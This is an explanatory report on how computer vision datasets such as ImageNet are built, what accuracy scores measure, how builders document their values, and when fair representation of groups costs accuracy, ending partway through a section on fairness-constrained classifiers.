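# Social Values and Accuracy Metrics in the Construction of Computer Vision Datasets

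## How image datasets are built and what their scores measure

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. Its tasks include naming the object in a photograph, finding pedestrians in the view from a car, and matching a face to a passport. Most current systems learn from examples. Their developers gather many pictures, attach a label or description (an annotation) to each, and adjust a model until its outputs match the annotations. The annotated collection is called an image dataset. It becomes a benchmark when it is paired with a fixed scoring rule that lets researchers compare models.

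People who build image datasets are expected to represent people and places fairly, which means including enough examples of different groups, describing them in acceptable terms and treating them properly while making the dataset. They are also expected to help models score well, because researchers judge datasets largely by the accuracy of the models trained or tested on them. Often the same work serves both goals. When it does not, the outcome depends a good deal on what the accuracy score counts, which depends on how they built the dataset.

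### Building ImageNet

Every dataset is built for a task. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) explain in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* that the annotations determine what a model will learn to predict. For example, a dataset of faces labeled with ages can teach a model to estimate ages. The best-known task for ImageNet, a collection that Princeton University researchers presented in 2009, is classification, in which the model must name the object in a photograph.

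The names came from WordNet, a database of English that sorts nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a tree, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, planned to illustrate most of WordNet's 80,000 or so noun sets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. At publication they had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By August 2014 the collection held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. (WordNet also supplied some offensive categories for people.)

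Most research uses only 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, which the team picked for an annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. In the first year, the organisers drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether models could tell very similar things apart. The list now has 120 breeds. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ask whether it captures human experience or the outlook of dog owners.

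The builders collected pictures by web scraping, the automatic copying of images from websites, usually without asking the people shown. They entered each category's synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so they also added words from broader categories higher up the tree ("whippet", then "whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category, which they needed because only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

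Translation widened the pool of images, but images on the web are still geographically skewed. Xiang (2024) notes in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* that photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site and one of ImageNet's sources, lean towards the Western developed countries where most of its users live. Xiang also traces the field's dependence on scraping to the success of ImageNet, whose method most large image datasets have since copied.

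People then had to remove the nine-tenths of candidate images that were bad. In *Where have we been?*, a set of slides on the project's history, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) recall the calculation that ruled out using students. Having three people check each of 10,000 candidates in 40,000 categories, at two images a second, would take about 19 person-years of nonstop work. The team turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where some 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the images between 2007 and 2010.

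Each worker saw a category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and picked the images that contained the object. An image went into the dataset once a convincing majority had voted for it. The number of votes needed varied by category, so the team first measured how far workers agreed by collecting at least ten votes per image on a sample from each category. Images of a "Burmese cat" needed more votes than images of a "cat".

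Workers labelling ImageNet could only accept or reject the label supplied by the search query, without knowing what the other categories were. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) repeated this step on 10,000 images, showing workers other plausible labels one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, workers endorsed another label at least as often as the official one. The search engines, and any slant in their results, influenced the labels more than the voting procedure suggests.

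Estimates of the error rate differ widely. Deng and colleagues had independent checkers verify a sample and reported that 99.7% of labels were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues found five errors in 1,500 images they checked by hand, which gives the same figure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled 50,000 images from scratch and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. That figure includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also found that a third of the images contained objects from more than one category.

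Much of this difference probably comes from the question checkers were asked. A checker asked whether a picture shows a "tiger cat" may well accept any striped feline, but the same person may choose "tabby" or "tiger" when asked which of 1,000 categories fits best. Kisel and colleagues found many tigers labeled "tiger cat". The new labels also reflect their annotators' perspective. All seven annotators had European backgrounds, and Volkov and colleagues warn that cultural nuance may be lost in categories such as the abaya, a loose robe that many Muslim women wear.

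Builders also divide the images before release. A model learns from the training set, and researchers score it on a test set of images it has not seen, because otherwise it could do well by memorising. The competition version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, 100,000 test images and 50,000 validation images, which are also held out from training. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers usually report scores on the validation set instead. Its images are up to three years newer than the training images, and the two sets do not quite match. Kisel and colleagues found canoes in the training images for "canoe" but only kayaks in the validation images. One building in Buenos Aires appears in 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium".

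The last step is releasing the dataset. According to its download page, ImageNet does not own the copyright of the images and offers access for non-commercial research and education. Under the ImageNet terms, researchers take full responsibility for their use of the images, and Princeton and Stanford may end anyone's access at any time. The 1,000-category version is also on Kaggle, a public site for data competitions.

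### What an accuracy score counts

The ImageNet competition allowed a model five guesses per image and counted it right if any of them matched the label, since a photograph labeled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The winning error rate on this "top-5" measure fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. The stricter "top-1" measure allows one guess. Volkov and colleagues describe top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as still the most widely reported number in visual recognition. Denton, Hanna and colleagues argue in *Bringing the People Back In* (2020) that once a benchmark gains this kind of authority, researchers equate a better score with progress in the field.

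Both measures are versions of average accuracy:

average accuracy = test images the model gets right ÷ all test images

Every image counts the same, whoever or whatever it shows. Now suppose somebody sorts the test images into groups, by country for instance, so that each image belongs to exactly one. That makes three further measures possible:

group accuracy = images of the group the model gets right ÷ all test images of the group

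worst-group accuracy = the lowest of the group accuracies

accuracy gap = the highest group accuracy − the lowest group accuracy

These are tied to the average by simple bookkeeping. If a group has n images and the model's accuracy on it is a, the group contributes n × a correct answers. Adding up the contributions of k groups and dividing by the total number of images, N, gives:

average accuracy = (n₁/N) × a₁ + (n₂/N) × a₂ + … + (nₖ/N) × aₖ

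Average accuracy is the sum of the group accuracies, each weighted by the group's share of the test set. Usually nobody chose those weights, which depend on what images the collectors happened to find. ImageNet is a partial exception because its validation set has 50 images per category, so each category counts equally. But 120 of its 1,000 categories are dogs, so dogs make up 12% of the score, and nothing fixes the share of photographs from India or from poor households.

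The weights can matter a lot. In an invented example, a test set has 900 images of group A and 100 of group B, and Model 2's training set was more representative than Model 1's.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on group A (900 images) | 98% (882 right) | 96% (864 right) |
| Accuracy on group B (100 images) | 70% (70 right) | 85% (85 right) |
| Average accuracy | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| Average with equal group weights | 84% | 90.5% |
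| Worst-group accuracy | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy gap | 28 points | 11 points |

Model 2 gets 18 fewer images of group A right than Model 1 and 15 more of group B. It therefore ranks second on a leaderboard, three images behind, although it halves the error rate for group B. If the two groups had equal weight, Model 2 would rank first. The models tie when group B makes up 2/17 of the test set, or just under 12%, so Model 2 would also have come first if a test set of the same size had included 120 images of group B instead of 100.

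A difference of three images in a thousand is also small enough that a different sample of test images could reverse it. The 15-point difference on group B is harder to attribute to chance, although a score of 70% on 100 images has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Small groups get little weight in the average, and their own scores are less certain.

None of the alternatives is neutral. Equal weighting makes each image of group B count nine times as much as one of group A. If nine in ten future users belong to group A, the ordinary average better predicts the model's total number of mistakes, though a member of group B can learn very little from it about how often the model will be wrong for them. The accuracy gap can also mislead. A model that scored 72% on A and 70% on B would have a gap of only two points but would be no more accurate for either group than Model 1. Narrowing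 a gap this way is called levelling down.

Unlike an overall average, group measures require a record of which group each image belongs to. Xiang explains that these records are hard to get because census categories for ethnicity differ between countries, some governments refuse to collect data on race, and asking people about their race raises privacy concerns.

All these formulas are also limited because they count an answer as right when it matches the label. When Volkov and colleagues rescored models against their new labels, which accept any clearly visible object, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at 91.3% or 91.4%. Part of the original gap between the two models therefore came from the labels rather than from how well each model recognizes objects. Tsipras and colleagues suggest how this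 happens. In nearly a third of the images with several objects, the official label was not what people considered the main object, yet models predicted that label far more often than chance would explain. Shown a soldier in a spiked helmet, people named the uniform and models named the helmet, probably because the models had learned which of the two ImageNet tends to label.

### Three senses of fair representation

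*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of fairness, based on interviews with 30 people who build datasets. Fair composition concerns who and what appears in the data. Fair process concerns how the makers treat the people involved, both the subjects of the images and the workers who annotate them. Fair release concerns who can inspect and use the finished dataset.

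Of these, an accuracy score can register only composition, and only some of it. If a model does badly on a group because the training set has few images of it, the score will drop only if the test set contains enough of the group for the errors to appear. Test sets often do not, because builders tend to draw both sets from the same sources, so a group missing from one is also missing from the other. The score also does not reflect how a dataset portrays people. Xiang notes that widely used datasets show women cooking far more often than men. A model could label every one of those pictures correctly and show no gap in accuracy between women and men. If a label is an insult, the score counts the model as correct for repeating it.

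A model's accuracy score does not reflect how a dataset was made. If two datasets had identical images and labels, but one was scraped without permission and the other was made with subjects who agreed and were paid, any model would score the same on both. Asking permission may change which images a builder ends up with, or how many, and this change in the images may affect accuracy.

Good scoring practice can conflict with openness when a dataset is released. Keeping the test labels secret stops competitors from tuning their models to the answers, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether those answers are right. Volkov and colleagues could find the errors in ImageNet's validation labels because those labels are public. Nobody outside the project can check the labels for the 100,000 test images.

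## What dataset builders write and say they value

Outsiders depend mostly on what a dataset's builders wrote to learn how it was made. Scheuerman and colleagues did the first large study of those writings in computer vision. They wanted to know what builders consider worth reporting, what they leave out, and what these choices suggest about the builders' priorities.

They began with 50,694 computer vision papers published by the IEEE, an engineering society. They used the papers' keywords to list the field's tasks, such as pedestrian detection and gender classification, then sampled papers on each task to see which datasets researchers used. After following up references, they had 487 datasets. From these they took the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and sampled another 100, keeping the original proportions of datasets about faces, bodies and other subjects. The 113 datasets had 114 publications,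 because ImageNet had two major papers. The publications date from 1994 to 2020, with an average of 2011, so many of the builders were writing years before anyone proposed the documentation standards that researchers now recommend.

For each publication, the team filled in a form of 95 variables, such as whether the dataset shows people, who annotated it and whether it is still online. They also pulled out every statement that implied something was good or important, labelled these line by line and grouped the labels into themes. For example, ImageNet's builders write of using Mechanical Turk to obtain "accurate annotations", which implies that they value accuracy.

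One weakness is that the team did not calculate an inter-rater statistic, which measures how often independent readers would code the same paper the same way. The first author did most of the coding, and the three authors checked a few of each other's entries and discussed their disagreements. They argued that the coding needed too much interpretation for a formal statistic to be useful. This weakness matters mainly for deciding which values a phrase expresses, and little for counting web addresses. The authors accept that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

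### What the papers report

The counts have different bases, because only 100 of the datasets show people and only 63 of the 114 papers involve human annotation.

| What the builders reported | Count |
|---|---|
| A new algorithm alongside the dataset | 97 of 114 |
| Demographics of the people shown | 41 of 100 |
| An ethics review | 5 of 100 |
| Any privacy consideration | 5 of 100 |
| Some description of the annotators | 40 of 63 |
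| Demographics of the annotators | 5 of 63 |
| Whether the annotators received pay | 4 of 63 |

Builders gave an average of 41% of a paper's paragraphs to the dataset, but most papers are either almost entirely about the dataset or hardly about it at all. Builders often gave more attention to equipment than to people. For example, the paper on CMU Multi-PIE, a face dataset, lists the 15 cameras, 18 flashes and set of Linux computers used to build it.

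A team could have paid its annotators well and passed an ethics review without mentioning either in its paper. Some papers, though, do describe what happened. The paper on a database of faces before and after plastic surgery says that privacy made such pictures extremely difficult to collect, and the team then took them from the web. The M3 paper reports as a difficulty that some recruits decided against giving their fingerprints.

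Several of the qualities that dataset builders praised are tied to accuracy scores. They wanted "challenging" data, which often meant data on which existing models did badly. The INRIA Pedestrian paper introduced a new dataset because its algorithm was nearly perfect on an older test set. The BigHand2.2M paper, which presents a dataset of hand poses, used the performance of models trained on its data as evidence that the annotations were correct.

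Dataset builders wanted "diverse" data, by which they usually meant varied lighting, camera angles, poses and backgrounds. When they applied the word to people, they most often meant age. They generally justified this variety by saying that it makes models more accurate. Of the 113 datasets, only the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark explicitly linked skewed data to discrimination.

Adding diversity to improve accuracy can still lead to fairer datasets. A builder who adds older faces to raise a score also makes the dataset represent older people better. But this reason for adding diversity is weak for groups with few test images, because those images barely affect the average score. Some builders treated unusual people as the source of the error. OU-ISIR is a dataset for recognising people by their walk, and its builders attributed failures to subjects who raised their arms higher than most or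 wore a long dress or coat.

### Four pairs of values

Scheuerman and colleagues sum up these patterns as four values that builders favour, each at the expense of another.

Valuing efficiency over care means preferring to collect and label images quickly and cheaply rather than working more slowly and with more thought for the people involved. The makers of the Stanford Region Labeling Dataset, for example, advertised that their annotations had cost less than $250. The study's example of care is CAFE, a set of photographs of children's facial expressions. Its builders obtained parents' consent, took the pictures in a studio and went through an ethics review that required them to set out possible harms.

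To encourage care, Scheuerman and colleagues recommend asking permission from copyright holders or the people shown, paying both subjects and annotators, seeking ethics review and controlling access to sensitive data. They acknowledge that studio pictures are slow to produce and tend to be less varied and realistic, so care can reduce accuracy. Care can also improve accuracy, and they cite research finding that good answers on Mechanical Turk required pay above the minimum wage.

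Valuing universality over contextuality means presenting a dataset as a picture of the whole world. The builders of one collection of faces from the web described the age estimator they trained on it as "universal" because internet images are so diverse. Contextuality means building for a particular place, time or use. For example, the makers of NOAA Fisheries, a dataset for recognising live fish, collected and classified images to suit that purpose. The recommended practice is to name the intended setting and study it beforehand with surveys, interviews or observation. A narrower dataset can cover its subject more thoroughly, but a good score on fish is little evidence of how well a model would work for any other use.

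The third pair, impartiality over positionality, concerns the people who choose and label the images. Positionality is the way a person's social and professional position shapes what they see and how they label it. Most builders treated this influence as contamination. The makers of PASCAL VOC, an object recognition dataset, called its personal photographs very "unbiased" because nobody had taken them for computer vision research, although people who take holiday pictures also choose what to photograph.

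Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that builders publish a positionality statement, a short account of how their training, nationality or other circumstances may have influenced the work. Their own covers their academic backgrounds and notes that all three did the research at Google. They also recommend reporting annotators' demographics, recruiting annotators with relevant experience, and writing an ethics statement that can include uses the builders refuse to condone. They add that nobody should feel obliged to disclose something that could endanger them. A positionality statement shows readers whose judgement lies behind the labels, but finding out which labels would change with different annotators requires comparing the annotators' work. They cite one comparison in which people familiar with gang activity labelled Twitter posts significantly differently from people who were not.

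The last value, model work over data work, means that the field rewards new algorithms more than the upkeep of datasets. Of the 69 web addresses printed in the dataset papers, 46 still worked when the team checked. Only three datasets had a DOI, an identifier that keeps working when a website moves, and only CAFE was in an institutional repository. The team recommends using both DOIs and repositories, planning for maintenance before release, publishing detailed documentation, and giving dataset papers their own place at conferences and in teaching.

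Not all of these pairs are conflicts between fairness and accuracy. Hiring expert annotators uses money that could have bought more data, but getting a DOI or adding a sentence about pay doesn't change any image or label. When builders skip either of those last two steps, neglect is a better explanation than a trade-off.

### What datasheets do and fail to do

Documentation schemes are meant to correct this kind of neglect. The best known is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, based on those used in the electronics industry. Ciston (2025), in a guide to working with machine learning datasets, defines it as a document that covers a dataset's contents, purpose, collection, recommended uses and ethical considerations. The builder answers a long list of questions on these topics. Other researchers have proposed "nutrition labels" and "data statements", which apply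 to language data and include the backgrounds of speakers and annotators.

A completed datasheet can show a user that a face dataset has few older people, or that nobody asked the subjects for permission. Filling one out may also help builders notice such problems. However, Scheuerman and colleagues found that most of these documentation schemes give builders no clear guidance on stating their values. A team can describe its categories in full without explaining why it chose them. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues add that documentation often omits the compromises builders made before and during collection.

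The quality of datasheets is another problem. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) points out that they consist of open-ended questions with no standard for judging the answers. Builders can be vague, and reviewers often lack the time or guidance to challenge them. The paper proposes DataRubrics, a scoring guide with ten dimensions, including data sources, annotators and quality checks. Each judgement requires a reason and a reference to the paper being assessed. This would make weak documentation easier to spot, but none of the ten dimensions deals specifically with consent or with how a dataset portrays people, so a scraped dataset with careful documentation could score very well.

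### Testing a claim of diversity

In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined how dataset builders use "diversity", a popular term in the field. They collected 135 image and text datasets whose creators had presented them as more diverse, in papers published up to September 2022. The creators used the word for variety in clothing, weather, ethnicity, verbs and annotators' personalities. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. For 13 of the 21 datasets that builders had collected in real-world settings, the papers left out information such as where, when or by whom the data was collected.

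Describing a dataset as "diverse" can be misleading. In *Analyzing Representation and Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, a bachelor's thesis on three face datasets, Vinasiththamby (2026) found documentation that described data as diverse although some groups were heavily underrepresented.

Zhao, Andrews and colleagues propose to treat diversity as social scientists treat other qualities that nobody can observe directly. They say builders should first define the concept, then choose indicators, which are things they can count or measure. One team wanted geographic diversity because earlier datasets leaned towards America and Europe, so it used photographers in 63 countries. Indicators can differ even when the stated goal is the same. Two teams described the weather in their datasets as diverse, but one sorted it into nine categories and the other into three.

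Then builders should test the result. A collection method is reliable if repeating it gives a similar dataset, and valid if the dataset has the kind of diversity its builders defined. There are two useful checks of validity:

- Measures of the same thing should agree. If two datasets claim the same kind of diversity and use the same categories, a model trained on one should do about as well on the other as on its own test images.
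- Measures of unrelated things should not move together. In an early dataset of questions about pictures, a model could score well by answering "yes" to any question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the picture. The variety of question types had become tangled up with the answers.

Builders often use model accuracy instead of measuring diversity directly. They evaluated 48.5% of the datasets by testing a newly proposed model. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues object that a higher score may not reflect a more diverse dataset, since a model can improve by exploiting patterns like the one in the picture questions.

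Zhao, Andrews and colleagues apply the method to SA-1B, the dataset behind Segment Anything, a Meta model that outlines objects in pictures. SA-1B contains 11 million images and 1.1 billion masks, each marking the pixels that belong to one object. Its builders said they wanted more geographic diversity to produce fairer models. The researchers define this diversity by the country where a picture was taken and that country's income level. They add a second kind of diversity, covering the size, shape and number of objects.

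SA-1B's builders had clear indicators for the objects:

relative size = √(mask area ÷ image area)

shape complexity = 1 − (mask area ÷ area of the mask's convex hull)

An object covering 4% of a picture has a relative size of 0.2. The convex hull is the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the object. A round plate fills its hull and scores 0 for complexity, while a starfish that fills half its hull scores 0.5.

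Geography was harder to determine. The builders used software to find place names in each picture's caption, then looked up the country's World Bank income category. The software can confuse Georgia the country with the US state. Even when it identifies the country correctly, a picture from central Mumbai and one from a remote village both count only as India.

SA-1B's builders also tested their claims of diversity unevenly, with the weakest support for geographic diversity, which matters most for fairness. They compared their masks with those in two established datasets, COCO and OpenImages, and found a similar spread of shape complexity, more variety in size and more masks per picture. For geography, they showed how many images came from each country but did not test whether objects looked different from place to place, which is the reason to want geographic diversity. A third party supplied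 the photographs, and its instructions to photographers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the variety came from planning or simply from collecting 11 million pictures.

This method exposes vague claims, but it doesn't determine which kind of diversity builders should want. A team could define diversity as variation in the weather, measure it perfectly and still photograph only rich neighbourhoods. The method also takes time, and Zhao, Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that the extra curation may make very large datasets harder to build.

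### What builders say in interviews

Published papers rarely record what builders wanted to do but could not. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues asked 30 dataset curators about this in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes between November 2023 and March 2024. One question was about a time when the curator had given up something for fairness, or fairness for something else.

Size was a recurring problem. One curator doubted that anyone would train models on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Another pointed out that nobody could find and ask every person in a collection of a billion faces. Because of such trade-offs, some curators leaned towards small datasets for testing models. A test set can show that a model fails on a group, but somebody still has to find the training images needed to fix the model.

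Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, found a similar pattern in the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices, many of them video collections. Builders mostly recorded people directly for datasets of up to ten hours, but relied mostly on scraping for those above 1,000 hours. One exception was Ego4D, whose builders gathered about 3,670 hours of video by recording people directly and by paying contributors through crowdsourcing.

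Curators also settled for coarser categories than they wanted. One said the ideal categories would be as fine as possible, but limited data and time ruled this out. Another used "Asia" as a category while acknowledging how much the region varies. If a model does well on pictures from Japan and badly on pictures from Nepal, a single accuracy figure for Asia can hide the difference, just as an overall average does.

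Some conflicts arose with reviewers, who may expect annotators to agree and treat low agreement as a sign of poor data. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge whether people in photographs look "professional", and each says yes 90% of the time. They would agree on 82% of the pictures by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5. The annotators may have different ideas of what a professional looks like, though a reviewer might suspect careless work. With more annotators, a majority vote would make the labels look more consistent by discarding the minority's view.

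This seems to clash with the diversity study, which recommends that builders of image datasets report agreement statistics because none of those it examined did. But Zhao, Andrews and colleagues make an exception for datasets meant to capture different perspectives. Agreement is a sensible test of whether a picture contains a bicycle. To label the style of a building, however, one curator preferred a local expert, whose label might be better because it differed from everyone else's.

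New kinds of datasets are also hard to validate. A curator working on images from many countries said the team needed an existing fair dataset for comparison, but there was none. The curator also noted that stoves in ImageNet tend to look clean and new because many of the pictures come from shops. A model that does well on those pictures could do poorly on stoves in ordinary kitchens.

Cost is another obstacle. One curator struggled to find medical experts to annotate X-rays and other scans even at $75 or $100 an hour. Collecting images in remote regions may mean buying smartphones for the people who take them. Companies that manage annotators sometimes keep wages confidential, so curators who want to pay fairly may be unable to check. Clients can also be reluctant to spend money on small groups, which count for little in average accuracy. One curator in industry described being asked why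 the last 1% of customers mattered if the other 99% would be fine.

Curators had trouble keeping a dataset fair even after release. Some stored only links to images to avoid copyright violations. When links break, the dataset shrinks, and it can become unbalanced if some groups lose more images than others.

The interviews show how these pressures work but not how common they are. Of the 204 people the researchers contacted, 95 did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify. All the participants had chosen to build a dataset with fairness in mind, and builders with no interest in the subject might describe different priorities. All but three participants were based in North America or Europe, and more worked with language (16) than with images (9). The studies are also not fully independent. Morgan Scheuerman co-wrote the 2021 paper, the interview study and *TEDI*, and Alice Xiang co-wrote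 the interview study, *TEDI* and the paper on diversity.

### Whether documentation has improved

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, opened a section for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and encouraged authors to use datasheets. In 2025 it began to require dataset descriptions in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. Winata and colleagues knew of no similar requirement, or even active encouragement, at the leading computer vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV.

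None of the recent studies repeats the 2021 counts on newer vision datasets, so the evidence about practice is indirect. Winata and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, read up to 100 dataset papers per conference per year. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers with annotation guidelines and quality checks rose at several conferences. CVPR consistently had the lowest share, though it rose slightly in 2024. Small changes deserve some caution, because labelling these papers is difficult even for people. In a separate check of 100 labels that human experts had already reviewed, 26% were still wrong.

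The team also found that accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers were about equally likely to include guidelines for data collection. The team took this as a sign that the conference's policy affects even the rejected papers, but it could also mean that reviewers give the guidelines little weight.

Dataset builders seem to document ethical information less thoroughly than technical information. *TEDI* counted a topic as covered if the builders mentioned any one aspect of it, but licensing and ownership was still the only ethical topic covered for more than half of the 114 datasets. Information on consent and privacy was largely missing for scraped datasets. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 popular datasets on four public sites. Instructions for use were the most complete part of the documentation, while information on how the data came about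 and who would maintain it was very poor.

*CroissantMiner* (2026) cites two further analyses. One found that 40% of NeurIPS dataset papers address ethical concerns. The 2021 figure of 5 in 100 was much lower, but it counted only formal ethics reviews, which are much harder to produce than a paragraph about possible misuse. The other analysis looked at dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, and found that people fill in the responsible AI sections less than 2% of the time.

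*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) covers papers from 2018 to 2025 and finds that researchers, at least those working on language, often still don't report annotators' pay, demographics or training.

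## Whether fair representation must cost accuracy

Several of the curators whom Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed felt they had to choose between a fair dataset and a useful one. Mathematics can show when that choice is necessary, and the answer depends mainly on what a builder can change. Builders who decide which images to collect can often make a model both fairer and more accurate on average, up to a point. If they have to adjust a model without new data, they usually lose some accuracy on the test set, though the loss may not be real if the test set is wrong about one of the groups.

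### Dividing a collection budget

Suppose a builder can afford 10,000 training images, and the model's future users belong to two groups with shares of 90% and 10%. Error usually falls quickly with the first images of a group and more slowly after that. A simple formula with this shape is:

group error = 10/√n

where n is the number of training images of the group and the result is a fraction. A group with 1,000 images has an error of 31.6%, and halving that takes 4,000. If n₁ is the number of majority images and n₂ the number of minority images, the average over all users is:

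average error = 0.9 × 10/√n₁ + 0.1 × 10/√n₂

To find the best split, compare the value of one more image in each group. By calculus, an extra image lowers the average error by about share × 5/n^(3/2). If this figure were higher for one group, the builder could lower the average by swapping an image of the other group for one of that group. At the best split the two figures are therefore equal:

0.9/n₁^(3/2) = 0.1/n₂^(3/2)

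Rearranging gives n₁/n₂ = (0.9/0.1)^(2/3), so the builder should divide the images in proportion to each group's share raised to the power 2/3. The minority then gets 0.1^(2/3) ÷ (0.9^(2/3) + 0.1^(2/3)), or 18.8% of the images.

| Minority images out of 10,000 | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (proportional) | 10.54% | 31.62% | 12.65% | 21.1 points |
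| 1,877 (lowest average) | 11.10% | 23.08% | 12.29% | 12.0 points |
| 3,100 | 12.04% | 17.96% | 12.63% | 5.9 points |
| 5,000 (equal) | 14.14% | 14.14% | 14.14% | 0 |

Some oversampling of the minority improves both accuracy and fairness. Moving from 1,000 minority images to 1,877 lowers the average error and nearly halves the gap. Beyond that point, each further image lowers the minority's error but raises the average error, slowly at first. A builder could collect 3,100 minority images and still match the average error of proportional sampling. Collecting equal numbers from both groups raises the average error almost two points above its minimum.

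Proportional sampling does badly because the minority's error is still falling fast. At 1,000 images, it falls 27 times as fast per image as the majority's does at 9,000. Since the minority counts for a ninth as much as the majority in the average error, an extra minority image reduces that average three times as much as an extra majority image.

That factor of three also limits how much a builder who aims for the best average accuracy would pay for a minority image. Images from remote regions can be expensive. If a minority image costs more than three times as much as a majority one, the split with the lowest average error has less than 10% minority images, so fairness and average accuracy conflict from the start.

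### How far the budget result holds

The example is a special case of a result by Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*. They model a group's error as:

group error ≈ σ²/n^p + τ²/N^q + δ

Here n is again the number of training images of the group, and N is the size of the whole training set. The first term shrinks as images of that group are added, the second shrinks as images of any group are added, and δ is the error that remains however many images there are. If the exponents are the same for every group, the best allocation gives each group a number of images proportional to (population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1)). The example sets p to 1/2 and σ² to 10 for both groups and drops the other terms.

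Rolf and colleagues also prove that when σ is equal across groups, any group with less than an equal share of the population (below 50% with two groups, or below 10% with ten) should get at least its population share of the images. A builder who wants high average accuracy therefore has a reason to collect images of small groups, which undercuts a common excuse for neglecting them.

How much to oversample depends on the constants, though. If the minority were harder to classify, with an error of 20/√n, its best share would be 27%. If it were easier, with an error of 3.33/√n, its best share would be 10%, and for an even easier group it would be lower still. Slower learning also reduces the best share. With p at 0.2 instead of 0.5, and all else as in the first example, it falls from 18.8% to 13.8%.

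In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues trained models on 10,000 pictures of birds, horses, cars and planes to decide whether the subject travels by air or land. They treated animals as 10% of the population. The fitted exponents were 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, close to the 1/2 in the example, and pictures of one group did little to reduce error on the other. Average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Between those shares it barely changed, although each group's error changed considerably. A dataset builder working in that range can therefore reduce one group's error considerably with little effect on average error.

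Photographs of skin lesions fitted the formula less well, with exponents of 0.20 for patients aged 55 or over and 0.13 for younger ones. Of the 16,965 images in the full training set, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out improved the model's results on all the other studies. The formula cannot account for this, because in it adding images never makes results worse.

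Builders who cannot collect more images can give the minority group's existing images extra weight during training. Rolf and colleagues found that this weighting helped most when a group was very small, but that it helped less than a better mix of images did.

Sometimes the mix hardly matters. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trace this to the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image before choosing a label. If images with the same label get similar representations whichever group they show, then what the model learns from one group should carry over to the other. Their theorem covers two models that share a representation and differ only in the group mix used to train the final step:

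difference in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

The quantity ε is an upper limit on the distance between the groups' representations, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). If ε is 0.02 and the two models' overall accuracies differ by one point, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most five points.

To test the idea, Alloula and colleagues retrained the last step of trained models on 11 datasets of equal size, with a group's share rising from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data excluded that source. With two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or camera view raised group accuracy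 by two or three points.

A dataset builder could therefore measure the separation before paying for new images. The theorem only guarantees that the mix is unimportant when separation is low. The tests also used two-way groupings, such as white and non-white, which can hide differences within each group. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the finding to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups.

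Other recent theory also suggests that equal numbers from each group are not always best. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds that an efficient sampling plan takes more samples from groups that the planner weights more heavily and from groups whose outcomes are noisier. The paper compares this to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing a survey sample among parts of a population. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) examines whether full balance is the only training mix that works best across groups. In its model, accuracy changes continuously with the mix, so a dataset close to the ideal proportions should lose little accuracy.

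### The cost of constraining a classifier

The budget argument assumes that somebody can still collect images. Often the data is fixed, and a law or a client requires the model to treat groups alike. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, calculate the best accuracy that any classifier can reach under two versions of this requirement. Demographic parity requires the classifier to predict "yes" equally often for each group. Equality of opportunity requires this only among the cases where "yes" is correct.

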